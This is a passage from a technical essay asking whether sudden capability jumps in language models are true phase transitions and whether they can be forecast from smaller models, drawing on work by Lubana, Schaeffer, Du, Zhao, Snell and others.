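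In real networks, skills appeared at about the predicted times but took longer than predicted to reach full strength. As the amount of data grew, they appeared more abruptly than in the formula, where half the necessary examples already give 29 per cent of full strength. The results for width varied a lot between runs, because some networks used their nodes for a rarer skill before a more common one. Nam and colleagues also trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, with α = 0.9. Over five runs, the onset times followed the predicted k^1.9, which puts the fifth skill about 21 times later than the first. They did not repeat the tests for data and size on the transformer. The skills in their model are independent of one another, so it cannot describe a skill that builds on others.

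### A threshold borrowed from random graphs

Lubana and colleagues studied abilities that do build on others. They invented a language with 900 entities, which act as nouns, and 18,000 properties, and divided both equally among ten classes. A grammar determines the word order, and other rules determine which words can go together. For example, a man can walk but a telephone can't. Every entity can go with every property in its class, but the training sentences link each entity to only 15 per cent of those properties, so the model has to infer the other links.

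They trained a small transformer with two layers on fresh sentences at every step, so the number of steps also measures the amount of data. Besides writing sentences of its own, the model had to put scrambled sentences in order and write sentences that contained given words. Its training went through three phases:

1. Within about 100 steps, the model began to write grammatical sentences, though it still did badly on the other two tasks.
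2. At around step 1,000, it went from almost never matching verbs to the right subjects and objects to almost always doing so. Shortly afterwards, it improved at unscrambling sentences that require only this knowledge.
3. After some thousands of steps, it began to match properties to entities. Until then its score had stayed slightly above one in ten, the level of guessing among ten classes.

In the third phase, the score for properties reached 30 to 35 per cent. Lubana and colleagues estimated that a model relying on memorised pairs would have reached about 15 per cent by the start of that phase, and 20 per cent at best. The model must therefore have been inferring links it had never seen.

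The proposed explanation for the third phase is percolation, this time on a graph whose nodes are entities and properties. An entity and a property are linked if a training sentence has paired them. If "man" and "lawyer" are both linked to "tall", and "lawyer" is also linked to "stoic", a path connects "man" to "stoic" even though no sentence has paired them. The hypothesis is that the model can infer such unseen pairs once most of the entities and properties in a class are connected in one cluster.

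The threshold follows from the kind of branching argument that gave the critical point of Huberman and Hogg's search tree. Let |E| be the number of entities, |K| the number of properties, and p the probability that a given pair has a line between them. Anyone who follows a line to a property finds, on average, p(|E| − 1) lines to other entities, and each of those leads on to p(|K| − 1) other properties. One round trip therefore multiplies the number of properties reached by p²(|E| − 1)(|K| − 1). Clusters stay small while this factor is below 1, and a giant one forms when it exceeds 1. Hence

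p_c = 1/√((|E| − 1)(|K| − 1)) ≈ 1/√(|E||K|).

For 900 entities and 18,000 properties, p_c is about 0.00025, or roughly 4,000 lines out of 16.2 million possible pairs. Dividing the language into ten classes does not change the total, since each class needs about 400 lines. Just above the threshold, the giant cluster grows in proportion to p − p_c, so the transition is continuous.

More training steps mean more lines, so if the third phase begins at the percolation threshold, the number of steps before that phase should grow as √(|E||K|), or as |K|^0.5 if the number of entities is fixed.

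The formula predicts how the onset shifts, but not where it lies. About a quarter of the sentences describe a property of an entity, and each step used 128 sentences, so the data contain 4,000 different lines after about 130 steps. The third phase began much later. If the model had to see each pair several times to learn it, the estimated onset would be later, but the predicted exponent would also rise above 0.5. The formula is therefore best used to calculate how a measured onset moves, like the Clausius–Clapeyron relation.

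### One structure, two exponents

To test the prediction, Lubana and colleagues varied the number of properties, |K|, from 14,800 to 38,800 and plotted the scores against the number of steps divided by a power of |K|. For matching properties to entities, the curves for all the languages began to rise at the same point when the power was 0.5, as percolation theory predicts. The onsets of grammar and of verb matching did not move, which makes sense because neither depends on the number of properties.

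The model needs to know which properties go with which entities to be good at unscrambling sentences that mention a property, yet the onset of this ability grew as |K|^1.5 rather than |K|^0.5. When Lubana and colleagues doubled the number of entities, this exponent rose to nearly 2, while the exponent for matching properties stayed at 0.5. They have no explanation, but suspect that the onset of unscrambling depends on other things the model is learning at the same time.

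The number of properties grew by a factor of 2.6 across the tested range. With an exponent of 0.5, the model would take 1.6 times as long to learn the structure, and with an exponent of 1.5, it would take 4.2 times as long to start unscrambling. If both laws continued to hold for four times as many properties, these times would grow by factors of two and eight.

Predicting a dangerous capability means predicting performance on a task, but the theory covers only the structure underlying the task. A forecaster who applied the exponent 0.5 to unscrambling would raise a false alarm as the language grew. If the language instead shrank to a quarter of its size, the forecaster would expect the ability after half as many steps, but it would arrive after an eighth as many, and the forecaster would lose most of the expected warning time.

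The evidence for the exponents is also limited. A factor of 2.6 is a narrow range for establishing a power law, and Lubana and colleagues chose the exponents by how well the curves lined up. They could not measure the theory's order parameter, the size of the largest cluster, inside the network, so they used scores they expected to track it. The agreement for matching properties is still notable, because they derived that exponent from the data's structure before comparing it with the curves.

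### When nobody has designed the data

In all these cases, the researchers knew the structure of the data before training began. The student's teacher is a perceptron with weights of +1 and −1. Nam and colleagues wrote the list of skills and set their frequencies, and Lubana and colleagues knew how many entities, properties and classes their language had. Nobody has such a description of the text that large language models learn from. To apply the formula for skills to finding flaws in software, for example, we would need to know whether this ability is a single skill and where it ranks among all the others by frequency. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a survey of deep learning theory, observes that each theoretical approach reveals a real mechanism but brings its own modelling assumptions. The calculations described here depend heavily on their assumptions about the data.

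Some recent research starts instead from attention, the mechanism large transformers share for determining how much each earlier token influences the current prediction. Many abilities require sparse attention, which concentrates on a few relevant tokens and ignores the rest. *The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) combines experiments with an analysis of a toy model of how sparse attention develops. In slides on the same work, Lampinen, D'Angelo and colleagues explain that learning takes longer when sequences are longer or the data more diverse, and that repetition can shorten it. Researchers can measure sequence length and repetition in ordinary text without listing every skill in it, but this only partly relaxes the requirement because the theory still rests on a toy task.

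*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) connects the same mechanism to recognisable abilities, such as indirect object identification, which means continuing "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a bag to" with "Mary". This ability and the ability to complete repeated patterns appeared when the model abruptly learned the relevant attention pattern. In experiments on artificial tasks, the difficulty of learning a pattern depended on its sparsity, the length of the context and the architecture. Transformers with more attention heads, each of which computes its own attention pattern, learned more efficiently, and another kind of network outperformed a transformer on some tasks with complex patterns. A threshold calculated for one architecture may therefore not hold for another, just as the perceptron's upper threshold holds only for a particular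 algorithm.

In the same experiments, larger models acquired the abilities earlier on average, but the timing was partly random. In Cover's perceptron, by contrast, chance matters less as the network grows, and the threshold becomes a single number. If the timing stays random in large language models, even a correct theory would give only a range of onsets, and a safety forecast would have to use the early end of that range.

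## Do jumps in large language models meet the strict definition?

Nobody has calculated a critical point for a large language model. Researchers can still check whether its capability jumps behave like strict phase transitions, which would have to pass four tests:

1. **Order parameter.** There is a named quantity that tracks a structure the model has acquired.
2. **Control parameter.** Someone can vary a single quantity while the size of the system stays fixed.
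3. **Sharpening.** In larger systems, the change takes up a narrower range of the control parameter.
4. **Collapse.** The curves for different sizes fall onto one another after a rescaling of the horizontal axis that undoes the sharpening.

Percolation on a square grid passes all four. The width of its transition shrinks as L^(−3/4), so the curves for all large grids coincide when the chance of spanning is plotted against (p − p_c)·L^(3/4). The rescaling is essential because, if curves for different sizes already coincide on the original axis, the change is not getting sharper with size.

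Lubana and colleagues call an ability emergent only if several tasks improve together, at the point where the model learns a structure they all depend on. This condition is meant to rule out order parameters picked only because their curves are steep. The control parameter is harder to find. In physics it is typically a single quantity such as temperature, as *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points out, whereas a larger language model often differs from a smaller one in parameters, data and compute at once.

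Physicists have run such tests on random language models, which are untrained, randomly drawn grammars that generate strings of symbols. *Phase transition on a context-sensitive random language model with short range interactions* (2026) measures an order parameter and its fluctuations at several system sizes, and finds a transition for some settings but not others. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) explains why simulations of a related model had shown only a smooth change, although the model has a sharp transition in the infinite limit. The transition occurs where the grammar's temperature times the logarithm of the number of hidden symbols equals 1/8, so going from a thousand symbols to a million only halves the critical temperature. The steepness of a curve at one size therefore can't establish or rule out a transition.

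### Harsh metrics

A steep curve may also come from the marking scheme and not from the model. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that this explains most reported jumps. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and the answer counts only if all L tokens are right. If the errors are independent, the model's accuracy is

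accuracy = pᴸ.

For an answer of 20 tokens, p = 0.80 gives an accuracy of about 1 per cent and p = 0.95 gives 36 per cent. The model's error rate has fallen from one token in five to one in twenty, but on a plot of exact matches it seems to have acquired a new ability. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not independent, though the formula still reproduces the general shape of the published curves.

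Schaeffer and colleagues tested four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. When the answer had four or five digits, exact-match accuracy jumped as the models grew. When the same answers were scored by token edit distance, which gives partial credit, performance improved smoothly with size. The researchers also generated more test questions, because a test of 100 questions can't distinguish an accuracy of 0.1 per cent from zero. With enough questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact matches.

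Other model families showed the same pattern. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, exact match and multiple-choice grade accounted for more than 92 per cent of the abilities that earlier work had labelled emergent. Multiple-choice grade gives full credit if the model assigns the highest probability to the right option, and none otherwise. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to the options. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced apparent jumps in image networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing suitable metrics.

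Their survey of BIG-Bench partly relied on an emergence score, which divides the total rise in performance by the typical step between one model and the next. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) objects that this score can miss obvious jumps. For example, four models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent get an emergence score of 8.5, which is below the cut-off. The 2025 paper also lists tasks, including modular arithmetic and translation into phonetic script, on which performance jumps even under continuous metrics. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

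### When the harsh metric is the right one

In *Emergent abilities and grokking* (Windows on Theory), the computer scientist Boaz Barak compares a jump in accuracy to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height the athlete can jump increases steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Barak accepts that a different metric often removes the jump, but he doesn't conclude that all emergent abilities are mirages, because many real tasks, especially reasoning tasks, require a long series of steps, and one wrong step can ruin the result.

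A sharp rise in danger can be real even if the model's underlying skill improves smoothly. For example, an attack on a computer system that needs 20 correct steps does no damage after 19, so exact match measures what a defender cares about. This is a reason to doubt Schaeffer's suggestion, in a Stanford HAI article, that his group's findings could perhaps put to rest the concern about unpredictable emergent capabilities.

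A smooth metric can also be misleading. Lubana and colleagues give the example of a model that has to add 10 and 11. The answers 22 and 11 each have one wrong digit, so token edit distance treats them alike, although 22 is off by 1 and 11 is off by 10. A metric that ignores the structure of a task can improve smoothly without showing progress towards solving it.

The Brier score has a similar weakness. Suppose a model gives the right one of four options a probability of 25 per cent and puts the other 75 per cent on a single wrong option. Its Brier score is 0.75² + 0.75² = 1.125. If it spreads the 75 per cent evenly over the three wrong options, the score improves to 0.75, even though the right option's probability is unchanged. Smooth progress on this score can therefore come from spreading probability more evenly over the wrong options.

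### A threshold that does not sharpen

The best evidence for thresholds that remain when the metric changes comes from *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). Du, Zeng and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. They tested a checkpoint on 12 benchmarks about every 43 billion tokens and plotted the scores against pretraining loss instead of model size or compute.

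On eight benchmarks, scores rose steadily from the start as loss fell. On the other four (two sets of examination questions and two sets of mathematical word problems), all three models stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2 nats, and then began to improve. When Du and colleagues checked the two examination benchmarks with continuous metrics, the probability that the models assigned to the right answer also began to rise only below a certain loss. The Brier score was already improving at higher losses, but Du and colleagues caution that a better Brier score does not always mean progress on the task.

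These results are hard to dismiss as an effect of harsh scoring, but they don't pass the strict tests either. At any given loss, the three models' scores were indistinguishable, although the largest model had 21 times as many parameters as the smallest. Du and colleagues count this as a success because it means that loss predicts performance regardless of size. But a strict transition should sharpen as the system grows, so curves that coincide without rescaling are evidence against one. On a percolation grid, 21 times as many sites would narrow the transition to about a third of its original range. Unless parameter count is the wrong measure of size, the onset at 2.2 nats is a bend in the curve that doesn't sharpen with scale, rather than a strict transition.

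Loss is also an unusual control parameter because it results from training and developers do not set it directly. However, plots against loss make it possible to compare models of different sizes at the same loss, which plots against compute do not, and a fixed loss threshold could still be useful for forecasting.

### One size, two outcomes

A model's seed is a number that determines its random starting weights and the order of its training data. The seed affects when the model learns a sparse attention pattern, and it can also determine whether a model of a given size acquires an ability at all. Developers usually train only one large model at each size, so their plots can't show how much the seed matters.

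In one experiment from *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained 200 copies of each model size, differing only in their random seeds. At many sizes, the copies fell into two groups, one that had learned to handle the longer numbers and one that mostly failed, with few in between. As size increased, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the share of successful copies grew more gradually.

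When Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any single token of the answer, the copies still formed two groups, so strict exact-match scoring did not cause the split. In this respect, their results contradict the view that smooth metrics remove jumps. They also contradict the idea that models acquire each ability at a fixed size, because two copies of the same size can differ completely.

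Because training a large language model from scratch 80 times would cost too much, Zhao and colleagues took two existing models, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, randomised the last attention layer and the output layer, and continued training on a mixture of news and exam questions. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture. When exam questions made up 5 per cent of the mixture, most copies of the smaller model scored near zero because they failed to answer in the required format. At 10 per cent, the copies split into two groups, one near zero and the other at or above the level of guessing. Above 20 per cent, all of them reached at least the level of guessing. The experiment therefore mainly tested whether the models could use a multiple-choice format, and the copies shared most of their original training.

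A split into two groups is compatible with a strict transition. Near a first-order transition, a small system can be in either phase, as in the landscape with two valleys, so repeated trials give two clusters of results. A strict transition also requires that the range over which success goes from rare to nearly certain narrows as systems grow. The experiment with Qwen comes close to the right design for testing this, because the share of examination questions can serve as a control parameter separate from size. The larger model needed a much smaller share. But two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and Zhao and colleagues trained the larger model for five passes through the data and the smaller one for two.

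The split also makes an ability easy to miss. On the addition task, successful copies first appeared at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer when the number of layers was fixed, well below the sizes at which most copies succeeded. If 5 per cent of training runs at some size produce a dangerous ability, a developer who trains one model has a 95 per cent chance of missing it, and would need 45 runs for a 90 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Developers who rely on single runs can therefore first see an ability at a much larger size than the one at which it becomes possible.

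### Claimed detections

Three lines of work report phase transitions in language models or related networks. Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, look for sudden changes in the text that models produce. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, track the vocabulary of one small model during training. Wang (2026), in *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers*, studies grokking, in which a network suddenly succeeds on unseen examples long after it has memorised its training examples. A companion paper, *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2026), applies the same method to even smaller networks. Measured against the four tests, they compare as follows:

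| Work | Parameters | Order parameter | Control parameter | Sharpening | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arnold and colleagues | 70 million to 8 billion | none, by design | number in the prompt, sampling temperature or training time | not required by their definition | not required by their definition |
| Hong and Hong | 3.6 million | statistics of the words produced | training time | untestable with one size | untestable with one size |
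| Wang, transformers | 6,635 to 115,003 | exponent D | training time relative to the jump | not shown | only for avalanche sizes |
| Wang, XOR networks | 81 to 2,001 | exponent D | training time | not shown | only for avalanche sizes |

Arnold and colleagues study the largest models and use the loosest definition, counting any sudden qualitative shift in behaviour as a phase transition. Their method compares the probabilities of a model's outputs on either side of each value of a control parameter, and a peak in the difference marks a transition. In one test, they asked models whether a number T is larger than 42 and varied T. The answers changed sharply around 42 in versions of Mistral and Llama 3 tuned to follow instructions or to chat, but untuned models showed no such change.

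Because the method needs no order parameter, it can find changes that nobody was looking for, but it does not explain them. When the prompt was just a number, all the Pythia models showed a peak between 2020 and 2021. The peak probably comes from Pythia's tokeniser, which encodes numbers just below 2021 as one token and larger ones as two, rather than from a change in ability.

Arnold and colleagues also varied the sampling temperature, which controls how often a model picks tokens other than the most probable one. For a Pythia model with 70 million parameters, they found peaks at temperatures of about 0.02 and 0.5. The output is practically fixed below the first peak, varied but sensible between the two, and random above the second. This resembles a physical system more closely than most examples do, with tokens in the role of spins. The natural measure of the system's size would then be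 the length of the text, but the outputs had only ten tokens. Users also set this temperature after training, so a transition in it does not show what a larger model will be able to do.

Hong and Hong trained their model to write in the style of Shakespeare one character at a time. During training, they counted correct and incorrect words, measured average word length, and compared the spread of the counts with what independent random events would produce. They report that these statistics changed together at a definite point, when the output changed from random fragments to coherent words, while the ordinary loss curves showed nothing unusual. The word statistics are a good candidate for an order parameter because they track a recognisable structure. But GPT-3 has almost 50,000 times as many parameters as their model, and we can't tell from a single model whether the change sharpens with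 size.

Wang is the only one of these researchers to use finite-size scaling. Wang's method starts with the gradient, the list of adjustments that training is about to make to a network's parameters. It places the parameters on an artificial random graph and lets those with the largest adjustments pass part of their adjustment to their neighbours, which can set off further transfers. The total number of transfers is the size of the avalanche. The largest avalanche grows as Nᴰ, where N is the number of parameters in the network, and gradients made of random noise give D ≈ 1.

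In transformers that learned to add numbers modulo 59, D was 1.12 before grokking and 0.92 after it. As the number of parameters increased 17-fold from the smallest network to the largest, the largest avalanche thus grew about 24-fold before the transition and 14-fold after it. In networks that learned the logical function XOR, D rose from 0.90 to 1.20. XOR has only four possible inputs and Wang used all of them for training, so these networks could not be tested on unseen examples. Wang interprets the two crossings of D = 1 as signs of a shared critical state, but because D crossed in opposite directions, it is unclear what a forecaster should look for in a new task.

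The curves that collapse in this work describe avalanche sizes, so they don't show whether the jump in test accuracy becomes sharper in larger networks. They collapse with an exponent close to 1, which noise would also give, so Wang relies on the crossing as evidence. In the transformers, the crossing was visible only when Wang measured each run's time relative to the epoch (pass through the training data) at which it grokked, because different networks grokked at very different times. This alignment is legitimate for analysing past runs, but it can't be done before the jump has happened.

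One result looks more like a precursor. In the transformers, about 100 to 200 epochs before the jump, D began to differ between runs that later grokked and runs that did not. Using this as a warning would still require networks of different sizes, because D describes how avalanches grow with network size and cannot be measured from a single network.

### A jump that needs no critical point

None of these studies shows that a jump in a large language model's performance is a strict transition, so premise 1 lacks support. But if Schaeffer and colleagues are right about a particular jump, forecasters can predict it without a critical point by extrapolating the underlying smooth quantity and then applying the marking scheme.

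Suppose a task has answers of 20 tokens, and a model's loss per token on the right answer halves with every tenfold increase in compute. The formula for exact-match accuracy then gives:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss per token (nats) | Accuracy per token | Exact-match accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 0.893 | 41% | 0.000002% |
| 10²¹ | 0.446 | 64% | 0.01% |
| 10²² | 0.223 | 80% | 1.2% |
| 10²³ | 0.112 | 89% | 11% |
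| 10²⁴ | 0.056 | 95% | 33% |
| 10²⁵ | 0.028 | 97% | 57% |

A developer who has trained only the two smallest models would probably see no correct answers in 1,000 questions, but could calculate all the other rows from those models' losses. If the answers were twice as long, the curve would shift right by a factor of ten in compute without becoming steeper.

The calculation works only if the trend in loss continues and the developer knows what a correct answer consists of. Barak points out that nobody knows how to break many real tasks into simpler, predictable parts before somebody has solved them. He argues that even a developer who can predict a model's overall loss exactly may be unable to say which tasks the model will solve that a model with a tenth of the compute could not.

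## Can a jump be located from scaling trends below it?

Forecasters usually predict a large model's score in two stages. They first fit a scaling law to small models and use it to predict the large model's loss from its training compute. They then fit a second formula to existing models' scores and use it to predict the large model's score from its loss. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes a version by Chen and colleagues that uses a regression for the second stage. The second stage has to link overall loss to particular tasks, which is the link Barak found missing. If it worked below a threshold, it could meet premise 2 by measurement, without a theory of why the jump occurs.

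### Why flat scores contain so little information

A simple formula for the second stage is a bent line, which Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, write as

score = B + A·max(E − L, 0).

Here L is the model's loss, B is the score from guessing, and E is the point of emergence, the loss (in nats) at which the score starts to rise. A is the steepness of that rise.

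Suppose a test has four options per question, so that guessing gives 25 per cent. If one model has a loss of 1.75 nats and scores 30 per cent, and another has a loss of 1.70 and scores 35 per cent, the line through these scores reaches 25 per cent at 1.80, so the bend is at E = 1.80. A model with a loss of 1.60 should then score 45 per cent. But if the best existing model has a loss of 1.90 and every model scores 25 per cent, the jump has not happened yet, and a bend at 1.85 fits the data exactly as well as a bend at 1.20.

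Forecasts can cover a much larger increase in compute after an ability has emerged than before. Snell and colleagues credit OpenAI with predicting scores across a 1,000-fold increase, but for abilities that had already emerged in the smaller models. Their own method, which starts from models that perform at chance, worked across a roughly fourfold increase at best.

### Moving the threshold within reach

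Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on examples of one task. Snell and colleagues found that fine-tuned models also stay near chance up to a certain point and then improve, but they start improving at a higher loss, meaning in weaker models. More fine-tuning data shifted that point further toward weaker models. Putting more examples in the prompt barely shifted it, but updating the model's weights in even a very restricted way shifted it about as far as full fine-tuning did.

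They used this shift to forecast when models would manage a task without fine-tuning, from a prompt with only a few worked examples:

1. They took between six and nine checkpoints from the training run of OpenLLaMA 3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters. Without fine-tuning, all of them scored at or close to chance.
2. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on sets of examples of different sizes, with two random samples of each size.
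3. They fitted the bent line to all the scores at once, and let the bend depend on the number of fine-tuning examples, D, through E(D) = k·(log D)^α + c, where k, α and c are constants. They call this an emergence law.
4. They set D to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt, such as five, and read off E.
5. They compared the result with the bend in the scores of the full set of models, including versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

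Step 4 is a long extrapolation because the smallest useful sets often had a few hundred examples. The natural logarithm of 300 is 5.7 and that of 5 is 1.6, so most of the distance down to zero lies outside the data.

The four benchmarks were MMLU (exam questions), GSM8K (school mathematics), CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) and CommonsenseQA. Snell and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if it came within 0.1 nats of the true bend, and all four did:

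| Benchmark | Forecast (nats) | True bend (nats) | Forecast was | Greatest look-ahead in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.855 | 1.814 | too early by 0.041 | 4.3× |
| GSM8K | 2.006 | 1.984 | too early by 0.022 | 3.9× |
| CoLA | 1.769 | 1.833 | too late by 0.064 | 2.3× |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.830 | 1.827 | too early by 0.003 | 1.9× |

Loss falls as models improve, so a forecast above the true value puts the jump too early. The CoLA error is the more dangerous one, because models acquired the ability earlier than forecast. Snell and colleagues also gave a 90 per cent interval for each forecast, and the true value lay outside it on MMLU and CoLA. Two misses in four is a poor result for intervals that should miss one time in ten, though four benchmarks is a small sample.

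The evidence is also somewhat weaker than four successes out of four suggests. Snell and colleagues compared their formula with a plain power law on these same benchmarks, and the formula generally did better, so the benchmarks are not an independent test of it. On GSM8K, three of the 3B checkpoints had already passed the bend, although they scored below 3 per cent, which a forecaster would have taken for chance.

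To measure the look-ahead, Snell and colleagues removed the latest 3B checkpoints one at a time and repeated the forecast. The look-ahead is the compute of the first model past the bend, divided by the compute of the best model in the earliest successful fit. Most of the failed fits had large errors. On MMLU, the error was 0.076 nats without the last two checkpoints, 0.66 without the last three and 2.3 without the last four. On CommonsenseQA, removing a single checkpoint raised the error from 0.003 to 0.985 nats. On GSM8K, the forecast failed narrowly without the last three checkpoints but succeeded without the last four, which Snell and colleagues attribute to noise. They count the later success, so the 3.9× figure includes the range where the forecast failed with three checkpoints removed.

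The intervals did not reveal these failures. In the failed CommonsenseQA fit, at least 95 per cent of the probability lay more than 0.85 nats from the true value. The forecasts also depended on which fine-tuning data were randomly sampled. When Snell and colleagues used only one of the two random samples of each size, the error on CommonsenseQA was 0.035 nats with one sample and 1.557 with the other. A forecaster who had not yet trained the larger model could not have known which forecast was more accurate.

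### What a tenth of a nat costs in compute

Developers plan their training runs in compute, so a forecast in nats has to go back through the first stage. The part of the loss above the scaling law's floor, called the reducible loss, falls with compute as R = a·C⁻ᵇ, so the compute needed to reach a given R is (a/R)^(1/b). If a forecast puts the jump at a reducible loss R and it really comes 0.1 nats lower, the compute required exceeds the forecast by a factor of

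(R/(R − 0.1))^(1/b).

The exponent b varies between studies. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, relate it to two others, one for how loss falls with parameters and one for data: b is their product divided by their sum. Two exponents of 0.3, for example, give b = 0.15. With that value, an error of 0.1 nats has these consequences:

| Reducible loss at the forecast threshold | Compute if the jump comes 0.1 nats later | Compute if it comes 0.1 nats earlier |
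|---|---|---|
| 0.6 nats | 3.4 times the forecast | about a third of the forecast |
| 0.3 nats | 15 times the forecast | about a seventh |
| 0.2 nats | about 100 times the forecast | about a fifteenth |

A smaller exponent makes this worse. With b = 0.10, the factor for a late jump rises to 6 at 0.6 nats and to 58 at 0.3 nats.

A forecast can therefore count as a success when its error is measured in nats and still be of little use for predicting how much compute the jump will take. The earliest successful forecast for MMLU missed by 0.076 nats. If the jump came at a reducible loss of 0.6, an error of that size would have placed it at about 2 or about 11 times the compute of the latest checkpoint, depending on the error's direction, when it actually came at 4.3 times. The problem grows with scale, because better models have less reducible loss left and each further reduction of a tenth of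 a nat takes more compute.

The floor is uncertain too. Lourie, Cho and colleagues fitted scaling laws to separate samples of 128 training runs of models with 4 to 34 million parameters. The fitted curves agreed near the data, but their floors varied widely. When they compared two transformer designs, one overtook the other at large scale only if they assumed each had its own floor. They found that such laws extrapolate well over about a factor of ten in size, provided that researchers first search hundreds of training settings at each small size. Beyond that range, the first stage can fail as well as the second.

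Snell and colleagues' only forecast for a model that did not exist shows how much depends on the floor. They fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 2 models on APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. Without fine-tuning, even the 70-billion-parameter model solved only 0.16 per cent of them. The emergence law put the bend at 1.361 nats, about 0.15 nats beyond that model. They converted this into a size of about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, or 225 to 830 billion under another method of estimating the uncertainty. Checking the forecast would require training a larger LLaMA 2 on the same data.

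For the conversion they used the losses of four LLaMA 2 models, which they read off a published plot: 1.75, 1.675, 1.575 and 1.5 nats for 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters. A power law through the first and last of these values stays within about 0.012 nats of the other two for a wide range of floors, yet the forecast size changes a great deal:

| Assumed floor (nats) | Parameters at a loss of 1.361 nats |
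|---|---|
| 0 | about 300 billion |
| 1.0 | about 445 billion |
| 1.2 | about 745 billion |

Both published ranges cover only the uncertainty in the emergence law. They treat the conversion as exact, so the real uncertainty is larger.

The training data can also move the threshold. Snell and colleagues repeated the MMLU forecast for OpenLLaMA V2, which was trained on a different corpus from the original. Measuring both series by their loss on the same held-out text, they found the bend at 2.226 nats for the first version and 2.318 for the second. The method correctly predicted that V2 would improve first. But the change of corpus moved the bend by 0.092 nats, almost the whole margin of error allowed for a successful forecast, so a forecast made for one corpus might fail for another. LLaMA 2's developers reportedly did not optimise its data for programming, so a developer who included more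 code might reach the APPS threshold well before 325 billion parameters.

### Once scores have begun to rise

Much of the literature on predicting scores assumes that the jump has already begun. One example is observational scaling laws, which Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2024. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as fitting an underlying capability axis to the benchmark scores of public models. This saves the cost of training a new series of models and uses correlations across many model families, but Snell and colleagues count it among the methods that need a score that is already improving smoothly.

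Even with such scores, extrapolation often fails. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported predictable scaling. Only 18, or 39 per cent, improved smoothly as loss fell. On the others, scores got worse, rose and fell, showed no trend, scattered widely or jumped. For tasks that jump, they point to a structural break, meaning the function that fits one part of the curve does not fit the rest.

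They also found that the trend for a task can depend on the experiment. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one group of models and improved smoothly in another, partly because the two groups faced different numbers of answer choices. Changing the text used to measure loss could even reverse which of two training corpora looked better. Some irregularity comes from limited evidence. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend across models with a narrow range of losses, but showed one over a wider range. The 39 per cent figure describes one collection of models and tasks, so it is not a general success rate, but it shows that a forecaster can't assume a smooth trend for a task on which nobody has yet seen improvement.

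Loss is a better guide when the training data stay the same. According to the 2026 paper by Lourie, Cho and colleagues, models trained on the same data with the same loss have the same capabilities, even if they differ in size, architecture or training settings. This agrees with the matching curves that Du and colleagues found for three model sizes. A developer can therefore compare designs by loss alone, but Lourie, Cho and colleagues note that the capabilities at a given loss can still be hard to predict.

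In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) train a neural network to continue the curves instead of using a fixed formula. It takes the scores from the first fifth of a training run, and the probabilities the model gives to individual tokens, and predicts the remaining scores. On 66 tasks it missed by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for a logistic formula, even though the formula was given the true future loss. The formula's error was about four times as high on unfamiliar model families as on new runs of familiar ones. These averages are weak evidence about jumps, however. On the ten main benchmarks, guessing each task's average score would have missed by only 2 to 9 points, so most scores can't have moved far.

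Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, use data from thousands of models to estimate what developers can achieve with a given amount of pretraining compute. For each amount, they calculate the score that only 2 per cent of models exceed. At 10²⁴ FLOP, it is 54 per cent on the hardest problems of the MATH benchmark. They fitted a curve of these scores to models from one period and tested it on models from the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the 98 per cent target. On mathematics, the curve kept rising, as developers got more out of the same compute by improving their post-training methods. Zhang and colleagues tested the curve only within the range of compute they had fitted it to, so it can't locate a jump beyond that range. But the results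 on mathematics suggest that a threshold stated in pretraining compute may fall after someone has forecast it.

### Signals below the threshold

Some measures change while scores are still at chance. Patel and colleagues measure how well a model predicts each step of an expert's written solution. A model that can't solve a problem may still give a high probability to the right next step once it has seen the previous ones. Patel and colleagues combine ten statistics, such as how often the expert's next token is among the model's top five guesses, with eight ways of weighting the tokens.

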